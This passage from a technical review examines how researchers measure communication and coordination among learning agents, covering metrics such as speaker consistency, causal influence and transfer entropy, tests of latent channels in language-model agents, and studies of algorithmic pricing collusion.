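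Using separate networks nearly eliminates speaker consistency in the games with two and eight actions but leaves about a quarter of it with four actions, although Lowe and colleagues write that it disappears. Some relationship between message and action can remain because separate networks still receive the same payoff tables. Speaker consistency also persisted with scrambled messages and fell with separate networks when the researchers let agents remember the previous five rounds and trained them with a different algorithm. It was then 0.169, 0.130 and 0.269 with real messages, 0.195, 0.127 and 0.208 with scrambled ones, and at most 0.019 with separate networks.

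The causal influence of the messages, also in nats, was tiny:

| Actions | Messages | Reported influence | Reported minimum | Excess | Games within 2% of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.408 | 1.386 | 0.022 | 89.3% |
| 4 | 6 | 1.797 | 1.792 | 0.005 | 97.9% |
| 8 | 10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0.000 | 99.9% |

Mutual information should be 0 when messages change nothing, but the reported minimum is the natural logarithm of the number of messages. A program would add exactly this constant if it computed p(a) by averaging over messages instead of summing. The constant makes the messages' effect in the third column look large and appear to grow with the size of the game. Whatever the cause, only the excess over the minimum measures the messages' effect. With two actions, mutual information can be at most 0.693 nats, so an excess of 0.022 nats is about 3% of the possible influence.

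The last column is also slightly misleading because 2% of a larger minimum is a looser threshold. It is 0.028 nats with four messages and 0.046 nats with ten. About one in ten of the smallest games exceeded the threshold. The excess in those games averaged at most 0.2 nats, so messages may have had a moderate effect in a few of them.

Lowe and colleagues also suggest inspecting the weights that connect the message input to the listener's network. If they are all zero, messages cannot have any effect, but nonzero weights don't prove that messages do. In these experiments, the message weights were about as large as the weights on the payoffs, which the agents did use.

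### Muting, scrambling and retraining

A simpler test is to switch the channel off after training and see whether reward falls. Lowe and colleagues advise against relying on it. Neural networks often behave erratically on inputs unlike those in their training data, and the listener may never have been trained without a message. Suppose a listener in the coin game can see the coin and receives random messages. Its network may still have come to depend on receiving some message, so replacing the messages with zeros may make its guesses worse, even though the messages never carried any information.

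Replacing a message with one from another round mostly avoids giving the listener unfamiliar input. This shows whether the listener depends on having the right message, but not how well the agents could perform without a channel, since a wrong message may mislead the listener.

Lowe and colleagues recommend measuring the benefit of the channel by training one set of agents with it and another from scratch without it, so that each set learns under the conditions in which it is tested. Scrambling the messages throughout training makes an even better control, because the networks then have the same size. The comparison needs many runs, because chance differences between runs can exceed the effect of the channel. It can also miss real communication if agents without a channel learn a convention that earns just as much reward.

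### Influence in the apple games

Jaques and colleagues tested their reward in two five-agent games where individual gain conflicts with the good of the group. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and agents cannot pick apples while they are there. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when agents have picked the apples nearby.

In the first experiment, the agents had no message channel, and the researchers rewarded some of them for influencing others through their actions. One influencer in Cleanup moved only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still, while other agents wandered about as they waited for apples. An agent that could not see the apples could therefore use the influencer's movement as a sign of whether there were any. In one recorded moment, the influencer set off towards an apple outside another agent's view, and that agent's action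 probabilities shifted. This description rests on selected moments from a trained team, but the influence score does establish that the other agent's policy depended on the influencer's movement.

An agent's actions can influence another agent without conveying information. In a small test environment, one agent could either eat apples or open a box in which another agent was trapped. It opened the box in 88% of episodes with the influence reward and in none without it. The influence score rose sharply when the box opened because the trapped agent could now do things that it couldn't before. Messages in a cheap-talk channel have no such physical effect, so influence through them is easier to interpret.

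The second experiment let the agents send messages through a separate channel. The researchers rewarded the agents' action policies only for collecting apples, but rewarded their message policies for influence as well. These teams learned faster than teams whose message policies were rewarded only for apples, and they collected more apples for most of training. In Cleanup, teams did best when the message policy received no reward for apples.

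Coordination scores for these teams showed that listeners responded to messages only occasionally. Still, across 100 combinations of training settings and random seeds, agents that others influenced more also tended to get more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues took this as evidence that the messages contained useful information, but the inference is weak because settings that help agents learn could raise both their responsiveness and their reward, even if the messages contributed nothing. Whether influence must benefit the listener is a separate question, and it is harder to answer when the sender can gain by lying.

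### When the measure becomes the goal

In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) added signalling and listening scores to both agents' training objectives to keep them from getting stuck ignoring the channel.

Their signalling term favours messages that vary widely across situations but are fairly predictable in any one of them. Simply maximising mutual information worked poorly because the codes that maximise it are completely deterministic, and the training signal becomes infinite for such codes. The researchers therefore aimed for about half the maximum message entropy in each situation.

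Their listening term compares the listener's policy with an estimate of what it would do if it had received no messages during the whole episode:

Σ | π(a | history with messages) − π̄(a | history without messages) |.

Removing all the messages at once deals with the majority-vote problem, where no single message changes the result. To obtain π̄, the researchers ran the listener's network with zeros in place of the messages and trained that output to match the listener's usual behaviour. The network was therefore trained to handle zeros, unlike one whose channel an analyst mutes only after training.

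In the researchers' first task, the sender saw one handwritten digit and the listener another, and the listener had to name the sum. Without messages, the listener could be right only 10% of the time. The researchers ran each version 50 times and counted a run as good if the final reward exceeded 0.2.

| Added to training | Good runs | Reward in good runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | – |
| Influence reward for the sender | 0% | – |
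| Listening term | 88% | 0.92 |
| Signalling term | 98% | 0.99 |
| Both terms | 100% | 0.98 |

The influence reward of Jaques and colleagues did not help here. Eccles and colleagues suggest that this is because the reward does not require the message to reflect what the sender has seen. In the coin game, a sender with a responsive listener could maximise its influence by flipping its own coin and reporting the result. The same reward may have succeeded in the apple games because they gave the agents more ways to find a useful signal.

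The second task, Treasure Hunt, was longer. One agent could find treasure in a set of tunnels but not reach it, and the other could reach it but had to search for it. With both terms, the share of runs that beat the best result achieved without communication rose from 28% to 94%. Even then, agents often learned a poor code, such as one that covered only a single tunnel.

Once agents are trained to maximise a score, a high score is no longer independent evidence that they communicate. Eccles and colleagues say that most policies that maximise their signalling and listening terms earn little reward. In the coin game, a listener that reverses every message from a truthful sender gets the highest possible listening score but loses every round. A sender could also get a perfect signalling score by reporting a detail unrelated to the coin.

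They therefore also tested the trained Treasure Hunt agents by overriding the channel after 100 steps and continuously sending the symbol that most strongly indicated a particular tunnel. In a typical run, the listener reached that tunnel after 36.1 steps on average, compared with 100.6 when the channel operated normally. This test measures how changing the message affects many later actions, whereas the one-step score measures only the effect on the next action.

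*Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) extends the approach to messages made of real numbers instead of discrete symbols.

### Influence that an agent could have

A sender that always emits 0 has no actual influence by the measures above, even if the listener would change its guess on receiving a 1. Transfer empowerment measures this potential influence. van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022), in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*, define it as

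max over ω of I(sender's action now; listener's next action | state),

where ω is any policy the sender might adopt. The sender need not follow ω, which serves only to find the largest amount of information that could pass through the listener's present policy. With a responsive listener in the coin game, the maximum is 1 bit, which the sender would reach by emitting each message half the time.

The distinction between actual and potential influence matters when researchers reward influence during training. Actual mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either agent's actions, so an agent has to keep varying its behaviour to earn the reward. This discourages the best policy if that policy is to do the same thing every time. Potential influence, by contrast, can stay high while both agents behave predictably.

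Van der Heiden and colleagues compared the two rewards in tasks where a sender guided a listener to a target. The table gives the average distance from the target after training, so lower is better.

| Training | Three coloured landmarks | Six unmarked landmarks | Hidden landmarks and obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.221 | 0.440 | 0.520 |
| With actual influence | 0.716 | 0.949 | 1.076 |
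| With transfer empowerment | 0.414 | 0.460 | 0.440 |

Transfer empowerment helped only in the hardest task, where it also cut the collision rate from 0.603 to 0.266. It made the agents perform worse in the easiest task, where the sender just had to name a colour. The poor results for actual influence are harder to interpret because the reward was not the only difference. Those agents trained independently, whereas the others used a method that shares information between agents during training.

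The researchers also held each message constant for ten steps and watched where the listener went. After training with transfer empowerment, the messages controlled the listener's direction almost perfectly, and one message made it stop. Agents trained on task reward alone never used the waiting action.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents, so an earlier paper by the same group, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020), proposes a version that takes less computation for large teams. This version measures how much all the agents' actions together determine the next state of the world, which is the team's control over its surroundings. That control can be high even if no agent responds to any other.

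### Interventions on language-model agents

In 2026, researchers applied the same tests to agents built from large language models. These agents start with extensive training on text, so they don't have to invent a code. Some exchange internal numerical states instead of words. People can't read these states, so it is especially useful to change them and observe how the listener responds.

In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) tested one such system with two sizes of the Qwen3 model. They held the receiving model and its prompt fixed and gave it either no message, the message written for the current problem, or a message written for another problem in the same test. Comparing accuracy across the three conditions separates the effect that any message of the right kind produces from the effect that depends on the message's content.

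| Model and test | Total effect | Effect of another problem's message | Effect of the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, school mathematics | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| 8B, school mathematics | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| 4B, competition mathematics | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| 8B, competition mathematics | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the first row, the channel's overall effect is close to zero because two sizeable effects nearly cancel. In the last row, most of the gain would remain if the receiver got a message about a different problem. The samples were small (40 to 100 problems), and the interval for the content effect in the last row includes zero.

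Zhang and Emu added another control, a message that the receiver generated for itself with the same amount of computation. On school mathematics, the smaller model did no better with the sender's message than with its own, although the content of the message mattered. A listener can therefore depend on a message's content even when it could have worked out the same information alone. They also found that large shifts in the receiver's predictions were not reliably associated with better answers, so influence and usefulness should be measured separately.

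Measuring a message's effect against silence can give a very different result from measuring it against a wrong message. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) tested models that write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. They gave each of two agents one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. The receiver was right 80.8% of the time with the correct message, 72.6% with no message and 46.8% with a message from another question. The channel added 8.2 points over silence, while the 34-point gap between correct and wrong messages shows how strongly the receiver depended on the content. Silence is a fairer baseline here than in most trained teams because the researchers left the underlying language model unchanged and trained only the parts that handle messages.

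In a simpler task, the same researchers changed the fact that the sender held. The receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the answer that matched the new fact in 72.9%. The matching answers are hard to explain unless the message carried the new fact. A fall in accuracy would be weaker evidence, since a corrupted message could lower accuracy just by confusing the receiver.

The choice of baseline also matters when agents communicate in ordinary text. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small language models play repeated games and exchange one non-binding sentence before each round. They then replayed the decisions with the history fixed and only the latest message changed, and computed how likely an agent was to switch actions between rounds. For the Qwen model, the partner's real message reduced expected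 switching by 12.94 percentage points compared with no message. Irrelevant text reduced it by 7.39 points, but increased it by 8.19 points when the prompt presented that text as the partner's message. The reduction due to the real content is therefore about 6 points if the baseline is irrelevant text that isn't presented as the partner's message, and about 21 points if it is.

They also found that pooling different situations can be misleading. For the Gemma model, the difference in expected switching between a selfish message and one that stressed mutual benefit was 11.90 points if the partner had just chosen one action and −24.32 points if it had chosen the other. The average, about −6, hides most of the model's response to the wording.

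Holding the history fixed can make a channel look less important than it is. Over whole games, messages reduced switching by 73.5 points in the Granite model, yet replacing its latest message with silence had almost no effect. Earlier messages had already shaped the moves that the replay held fixed. To measure the accumulated effect, an analyst has to change the messages from the start and let the agents play again.

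## When agents coordinate without communicating

Agents can get a high coordination score without communicating. They may coordinate because they see the same thing, formed a habit during training, or base their actions on a shared random event. They may also appear to coordinate when they are only chasing the same target. Some of these cases produce the highest possible score and others produce zero, so a low score does not show that agents act independently. Agents can also react to each other's visible actions without any message channel, and researchers disagree about whether to call that communication.

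Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) found in *Coordination Matters* that teams with nearly identical reward could coordinate very differently, so reward alone does not show how agents coordinate. In one task, agents had to divide up jobs scattered over a map. Penalising agents for choosing the same job changed how they coordinated but had little effect on their reward from the task itself.

### Both agents see the same thing

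Suppose both agents in the coin game see the coin. The sender reports it truthfully, and the listener ignores the message and names the face it sees. Message 0 always accompanies a guess of heads, and message 1 a guess of tails. The message and the guess share 1 bit, as they would if the listener relied on the message. Instantaneous coordination is therefore at its maximum, even though removing the channel would not change the listener's guesses.

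This example contradicts a table in which Lowe and colleagues summarise what each measure can establish. They mark instantaneous coordination as sufficient evidence of positive listening, but it is sufficient only if nothing else links the message to the listener's action. In their own games, both agents saw the payoffs, which could provide such a link. They also warn that listening is difficult to detect without an intervention, which is better guidance than the table.

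The problem remains when the agents share only part of what they see. Suppose the listener ignores the messages but sees the coin through a dirty window and identifies it correctly 90% of the time. The message and the guess share 0.531 bits of information. They share the same amount if the listener cannot see the coin and misreads 10% of truthful messages, so the two cases look the same in a log of messages and guesses.

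Conditioning on the coin removes the false score when both agents see the coin clearly. In rounds where it shows heads, the message is always 0 and the guess is always heads, so the message and the guess share 0 bits. But as in the game where the payoffs determined the announcement, the score would also be 0 if the listener copied the message, and only a false message could show whether it did.

### A habit formed in training

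Before they turned to random payoffs, Lowe and colleagues trained agents on games with the same payoffs in every round. One was the Battle of the Sexes, in which two agents each choose between an opera and a fight. If both choose the opera, the first agent earns 2 and the second earns 1. If both choose the fight, the first earns 1 and the second earns 2. If they choose differently, neither earns anything.

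The average reward was 1.500, compared with 0.75 for agents choosing at random, and speaker consistency was 0.000. The reported margin of 0.316, which is twice the standard error over ten runs, would result if one agent earned 2 in five runs and 1 in the other five. The agents therefore seem to have met in nearly every round, at the opera in half the runs and at the fight in the rest.

Within each run, both agents settled on a single action. The instantaneous coordination metric must therefore also be zero, even though the agents coordinated perfectly. A message would have been useless because each agent's action was already predictable.

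Pooling the ten runs would give the opposite result. Across runs, one agent's choice of the opera predicts the other's, so their actions would have 1 bit of mutual information. Pooling rounds from different stages of training can create a false link in the same way.

Habits can also take the form of fixed roles. Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022), in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, trained three pursuers that could see the evader but not one another. Each pursuer learned to approach from its own side, and the team captured the evader from the same angles every time. These roles worked when the pursuers were at least as fast as the evader, but failed when they moved at 80% of its speed or less. Pursuers that could see one another still succeeded at half the evader's speed.

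### A shared random signal

The habits in the Battle of the Sexes favour one agent for the whole run. If both agents could see the same fair coin flip, unrelated to the payoffs, they could choose the opera on heads and the fight on tails. Each would then average a payoff of 1.5 in every run. The mutual information between their actions would be 1 bit, although neither agent had sent the other anything.

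Agents can coordinate without communicating when each acts on what it sees of a random signal from outside the game. If no agent can gain by departing from this arrangement while the others follow it, game theorists call it a correlated equilibrium, an idea Robert Aumann introduced in 1974.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two cars at a junction. Exactly one car should go, and each should get its turn half the time. Suppose the cars decide independently, with probabilities p and q of going. They need

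p(1 − q) = 0.5 and (1 − p)q = 0.5.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives p = q, so p(1 − p) would have to equal 0.5. But p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, so no pair of independent policies satisfies both equations. A traffic light solves the problem, even if it runs on a timer that doesn't depend on the traffic.

Chen and colleagues prove that separate agents with a suitable shared signal can produce any mixture of joint actions that a central controller could. Their proof assumes that every agent sees the full state of the game. This assumption matters because a shared signal cannot give one agent information that only another has seen.

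A test of the idea used a version of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. Each agent chose one of two actions, and the pair of choices determined the team's move. The best strategy was to play three of the four combinations equally often and never play the fourth, in which both agents chose the action called "access". Agents that choose independently cannot do this, because if each sometimes chooses access, both will sometimes choose it together. After training with a shared random signal, the agents used each of the three good combinations about a third of the time. At exactly one third each, the mutual information between teammates' actions is 0.25 bits.

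Conditioning on the signal reduces this score to zero, but the analyst has to know what the signal is. It could be as ordinary as a step counter. If two cars take turns on odd and even steps, their actions share 1 bit of information, and an analyst could not tell why from a log without step numbers.

A message can also serve as the random signal. Suppose one agent flips its own coin, announces the result, and both agents choose the opera or the fight accordingly. The listener responds to the message and learns from it what the sender intends to do. This counts as communication, even though the message describes nothing in the outside world. Lowe and colleagues checked whether their agents used messages merely as a public random signal. If they had, randomly drawn messages should also have predicted the senders' actions, but they did not.

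### Phantom coordination

Grupen and colleagues call independent behaviour that gets a raised instantaneous coordination score "phantom coordination". They noticed it in greedy pursuers, which head straight for the evader and ignore one another. These pursuers' score rose slightly as they became slower, although the researchers had expected it to stay the same at every speed, as it did for pursuers moving at random.

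To find out why, the researchers looked at chases in which the pursuers had 40% of the evader's speed. In one, the three pursuers formed a triangle around the evader for 60 steps. The edges of the simulated world were joined, so one pursuer was equally far from the evader going left or right and kept switching between the two. The other two pursuers approached from above and below, and the evader zigzagged between them until a gap opened.

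Grupen and colleagues explain that the score averages these apparently coordinated stretches with the rest of the chase. The pursuers' movements are probably linked through the evader, which steers away from all of them. When one pursuer moves, the evader changes course and the others turn to follow it, so one pursuer's movement helps to predict another's.

An intervention can give a misleading result here. If the analyst moves one pursuer and lets the chase continue, the others may turn because the evader has turned. The effect is real, but it does not show that pursuers respond to one another. The analyst should instead change only the teammate's position in one pursuer's input, which will not alter a greedy pursuer's course.

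Greedy pursuers are a better baseline than random ones, because their score includes the effect of chasing a common target. The pursuers that Grupen and colleagues trained scored well above both. Part of the difference could still come from the evader, since a team in closer formation may have more influence on where the evader goes.

### Sellers that watch each other's prices

The best-known dispute about coordination without messages concerns pricing software. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two competing sellers that chose their prices at the same time from 15 options. Each seller learned by Q-learning and could see both prices from the previous period, but the sellers had no message channel.

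The researchers measured how far profits rose above the competitive level:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A Δ of 0 means full competition, and a Δ of 1 means the sellers earn as much as a monopoly would. The trained sellers reached between 0.70 and 0.90. Without memory of past prices, they gained little. When the researchers made them value future profits much less, Δ fell from over 0.80 to 0.16.

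Calvano and colleagues also forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. The researchers interpreted this as punishment for undercutting. They stressed that high prices alone do not prove collusion, because sellers might have failed to learn the best strategy.

Coordination scores are not very informative about these sellers. In 64% of sessions, both prices eventually became constant, so the coordination score, the mutual information between one seller's price and the other's next price, was 0. In another 24%, prices repeated every two periods. If both sellers alternate between two prices, each price perfectly predicts the rival's next one, and the score is 1 bit. Yet Δ was almost the same, 0.860 in the first group and 0.846 in the second.

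Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested whether sellers punish a rival's price cuts, using 1,024 trained pairs with frozen policies. A forced price cut made the rival lower its price in 1,013 pairs, but a forced increase, which gave the rival nothing to punish, did the same in 960. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from every possible starting point, so their return after a cut was not a specific response to cheating. The single-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best possible deviation would have raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average.

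They then paired sellers from different training runs. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.669 to 0.134. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar drop when they re-paired sellers that could keep learning. The high prices thus depended on the particular pair, much as the codes in the coin game do.

### Whether watching counts as communication

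There is a good case for calling this communication, because each seller's price depends on what it has observed, and changing that price changes what the rival does. These are the two conditions for communication, and neither requires an official channel. It also wouldn't make sense to exclude actions in general, because in the apple game, an agent that moved only when pursuing apples gave others useful information through its movements.

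Calvano and colleagues say that their sellers do not communicate. Competition law generally requires an agreement, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes, and a price that a rival happens to see is not obviously one. Unlike a cheap-talk message, a price also affects the rival's profit directly, so the rival may be adapting to the market. The sellers react similarly to price cuts and increases, which suggests that they distinguish little between the two.

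High prices can also arise when sellers do not take each other's prices into account. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) discusses several studies of such sellers. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that simple pricing software can raise prices without learning to make threats. It traces many earlier results to links between firms, such as experimenting with prices at the same time. Such a link is closer to a shared random signal than to a message.

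*Who Leads and Who Collects* describes research on German petrol stations in which margins rose when both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This suggests that the programs affected each other, but doesn't show how.

Grupen and colleagues adopt a definition of explicit communication in which the sender deliberately tries to share specific information. Implicit communication conveys information through behaviour without that intention. Because it is hard to say what a trained network intends, they study "implicit signals", which arise from an agent's physical position and which other agents detect. This avoids the problem of intention, but other agents can see an agent's position without learning anything new from it.

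A more useful test is whether an action reveals something the other agent could not already see. A sender that steps left on heads and right on tails reveals a coin flip that was hidden from the other agent. The frozen sellers have nothing comparable to reveal, because the previous two prices determine what each seller charges next, and both sellers saw them. Given those prices, one seller's current price shares 0 bits of information with the rival's next price. The sellers influence each other but do not pass on private information, and calling this communication without that qualification would overstate what the experiments found.

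### Telling the routes apart

An analyst can start by conditioning on everything that both agents see, including clocks and random signals. The next step is to measure whether the listener uses information that only the sender had:

I(sender's private observation; listener's action | listener's own observation, without messages).

In the ordinary coin game this quantity is 1 bit. If both agents see the coin it is 0, because nothing about the coin is private. It is also 0 for a fixed habit and for the cars at the traffic light. The formula leaves messages out of the listener's observation because including them would hide the transfer that the analyst is looking for. Once the message is known, also knowing the coin doesn't help predict the guess.

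A positive value is the strongest evidence of information transfer when the experimenter sets the private observation at random, for example by flipping a coin, because only information transfer can then explain why the listener's action matches the observation. But the value does not identify whether the information travelled through a message, a movement or an object that both agents were holding. To find the route, the analyst has to intervene on each possible route while leaving the others unchanged.

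Grupen describes a test for coordination between agents that have no message channel. The agents' networks first estimate a set of named concepts, such as a teammate's orientation, and then choose actions from those estimates. Overwriting an estimate with a wrong value lowered the reward of teams that coordinated, and the size of the effect distinguished them from agents that acted independently. This test can rule out phantom coordination because it changes an agent's estimates about its teammate without changing the environment.

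Pairing agents with partners they didn't train with is less useful for telling whether they communicate. It shows whether coordination depends on a particular partner, but performance will collapse whether the agents relied on a habit that requires no messages or on a private code.

### What cooperative benchmarks require

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, applied information measures to 37 scenarios from standard benchmarks. A Dec-POMDP is the formal model of a team whose members share a reward but each see only part of the world. The researchers wanted to know whether agents trained on these benchmarks really have to cope with hidden information. They used two common training methods, each with and without memory, and ran four tests:

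- **Memory:** whether agents with memory earn significantly more than agents without it, and whether their history helps to predict their actions.
- **Private information flow:** I(teammate's history and current observation; agent's action | agent's own history and current observation).
- **Action–action coupling:** I(one agent's action; another's action at the same step | both current observations).
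- **Directed action information:** I(teammate's past; agent's action | agent's own past), averaged over the episode. Unlike private information flow, it leaves out what the agents currently see.

The table gives the number of scenarios in which each test was positive.

| Benchmark | Memory | Private information | Same-step coupling | Directed information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (simple moving particles) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
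| SMAX V1 (combat) | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX V2 (combat) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax (jointly controlled robot bodies) | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi (card game) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 (shared kitchen) | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 (shared kitchen) | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
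| All | 43.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 81.1% |

Tessera and colleagues point out that the results describe the policies that agents learned, not what the tasks require. The results therefore don't show that coordination needed a teammate's hidden information in 70.3% of scenarios. Only the memory test compares rewards, and it concerns an agent's own past.

The definition of private information flow also has a problem. An agent that acts separately chooses its action using only its own history and current observation. Once the analyst holds these fixed, nothing its teammate saw can improve the prediction of that action. The true value is therefore zero for every such team, including one that communicates perfectly. Positive results must come from estimates that do not fully account for the agent's own information.

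The results for two benchmarks fit this explanation. In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and they rely on hints. The test found no private information flow, which is the correct result if the hints are part of what the receiver observes. In Overcooked V1, all agents see everything, yet the test was positive in one of five layouts. In Overcooked V2, whose designers deliberately added hidden information, it was positive in nine of eleven. Tessera and colleagues regard this rise as validation. The measure seems to respond to the added hidden information, but it does not show how much information passed between the agents.

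Action–action coupling has a similar limitation. Its true value is also zero for memoryless agents that choose independently. If the agents have memory, it can be positive because both remember something they saw earlier.

The thresholds were lenient too. The researchers shuffled each agent's actions within an episode and counted a result as positive if it exceeded the average shuffled value. Shuffling also breaks the link between an agent's actions and its own observations, so two agents reacting to the same event could pass the test. An average is also a low threshold when a scenario counts as positive if any agent under any training method exceeds it.

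Directed action information does not have to be zero, because a teammate's past can help predict what the agent is about to observe. However, it does not distinguish information sent in messages from information that travels by other routes. In one MPE task, a speaker that knew the goal guided a listener through a narrow channel, and the measure exceeded 0.15 of the remaining uncertainty about the listener's actions. In another task, agents with no message channel spread out over landmarks, and the measure reached about 0.12. Greedy pursuers would probably also score above zero, since one pursuer's past helps predict where the evader is now.

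The final table compares coordination scores with the effect of changing only what one agent receives from the other. Both are in bits where possible.

| Scenario | Coordination score | Causal influence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sender sees the coin, and the listener follows its messages | 1 | 1 | Communication |
| Both see the coin, and the listener ignores messages | 1 | 0 | Shared observation |
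| Both always choose the opera and ignore messages | 0 | 0 | Learned habit |
| Two cars obey a traffic light | 1 | 0 | Shared random signal |
| Greedy pursuers chase the same evader | Slightly above the random baseline | 0 if the evader's position stays fixed | Phantom coordination |
| The sender steps left or right to show the coin, and the listener watches | 1 | 1 | Communication through actions |
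| Two sellers keep their prices constant | 0 | Present: a forced price change alters the rival's price | Influence without private information |
| Two sellers alternate between two prices | 1 | Present, as above | Influence without private information |

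## Following information transfer over time and over training

Most of the scores so far relate a message or action to what another agent does at one later step. An agent's next action also depends on what it was already doing, so an analyst may want to know how much another agent's behaviour helps predict that action beyond what the agent's own past does. Transfer entropy was designed to answer this question, which concerns the steps within an episode. A separate question is how information transfer changes over training, as the policies themselves change and communication may start or stop. Transfer entropy can fail badly when researchers apply it to a record that spans training.

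### Transfer entropy

Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, pointed out that two signals can share information without exchanging any, because they have a common history or respond to the same input. Schreiber's measure removes what an agent's own past already explains. The transfer entropy from agent Y to agent X is

T(Y→X) = I(X_{t+1}; Y_past | X_past) = H(X_{t+1} | X_past) − H(X_{t+1} | X_past, Y_past).

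The first entropy is the uncertainty about X's next action when the analyst knows only X's past. The second is the uncertainty that remains when the analyst also knows Y's past.

In the coin game, every round has a new flip, so the listener's earlier guesses do not help predict its next guess. The latest message removes the whole bit of uncertainty, so the transfer entropy from sender to listener is 1 bit. In the other direction it is 0, because the listener's guesses do not help predict the next flip.

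The two sellers that alternate between two prices have a coordination score of 1 bit but a transfer entropy of 0. Transfer entropy conditions on a seller's own past, and each seller's last price predicts its next one as well as the rival's last price does. Schreiber found the same pattern in a simulated chain of linked units, where neighbours had 1 bit of mutual information and no transfer entropy once the units settled into a two-step cycle.

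The analyst must decide how many past steps to include, and including too few can create a false link. For example, two agents might independently repeat the moves left, left, right, right, with one agent a step behind the other. The leading agent's last move alone doesn't determine its next move, but the two agents' last moves together do, so a one-step calculation gives 1 bit of transfer entropy. With two steps of the leading agent's own past, the value falls to 0. However, longer histories require much larger tables. With two possible actions, a table with one past step for each agent has 8 cells, and a table with ten past steps for each has about two million.

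### Prediction and influence

If transfer entropy is positive in one direction and zero in the other, the first agent's past helps to predict the second agent's actions, but the first agent does not necessarily influence the second. Suppose two agents see the same fresh coin flip at every step and ignore each other. One immediately steps left or right according to the flip, and the other makes the same move one step later. The transfer entropy is 1 bit from the faster agent to the slower one and 0 from the slower to the faster.

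Schreiber acknowledged this limitation when analyzing data from a sleeping patient. Transfer entropy was larger from heart rate to breathing than from breathing to heart rate, but both could have been responding to something else.

Zero transfer entropy does not rule out influence either. Transfer entropy between the alternating sellers is zero, yet forcing one to change its price changes what the other charges. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, examined the same situation in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that switch on and off depending on their own state and their neighbours'. Where the cells repeated a regular pattern, transfer entropy was almost zero because each cell's past predicted its future. A causal measure based on interventions was still high there, because changing one cell would have changed the next. Averaged over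 the whole automaton, transfer entropy from a cell to its right-hand neighbour was 0.080 bits, and the causal measure was 0.523 bits.

Lizier and Prokopenko recommend first finding out which components affect which, by intervention where possible, and then using transfer entropy to measure how much they help predict one another.

### When the source alone predicts nothing

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) made a more basic objection in *Information Flows?*, arguing that transfer entropy does not measure a flow of information from one process to another even when there is a real influence and no hidden common cause. Their main example uses exclusive-or, which gives 1 if two binary inputs differ and 0 otherwise.

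In a variant of the coin game, the sender reports whether the coin has changed since the last round instead of reporting its face, sending 0 for "same" and 1 for "different". The listener repeats its previous guess after a 0 and switches after a 1. If its first guess is right, it wins every round.

An analyst cannot predict the next guess from the messages alone, because they do not show where the listener started, or from the past guesses alone, because the coin is fair. Each source by itself therefore provides 0 bits about the next guess. Together they determine it exactly, so the transfer entropy from message to guess is 1 bit.

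James and colleagues object to crediting this bit to the sender. By the same calculation, the listener's past also provides 1 bit once the messages are known, yet the guess has only 1 bit of entropy in total. They trace the problem to a common misunderstanding of conditioning. Conditioning on the listener's past removes information that the past and the messages each provide on their own, but it adds information that they provide only in combination. Transfer entropy is therefore the sum of the information that only the messages provide and the information that the messages and the listener's past provide only in combination. Separating these parts requires a definition of "unique" information, and researchers have proposed several but haven't agreed on one.

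The objection matters less when the goal is to measure how strongly the listener responds. Changing one message in this game reverses the guess, so 1 bit correctly describes the strength of that response. It does not mean that someone who intercepted the messages could tell from them how the coin landed.

In a second example, transfer entropy misses a real influence. Two independent random series determine a third by exclusive-or, but the transfer entropy from each of them to the third is 0. The coin game with a key has the same structure, and also conditioning on the key raises the transfer entropy from the message to 1 bit. This version, called conditional transfer entropy or causation entropy, has the same difficulty in assigning credit, because the transfer entropy from the key is also 1 bit when conditioned on the message.

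### Predators and robot footballers

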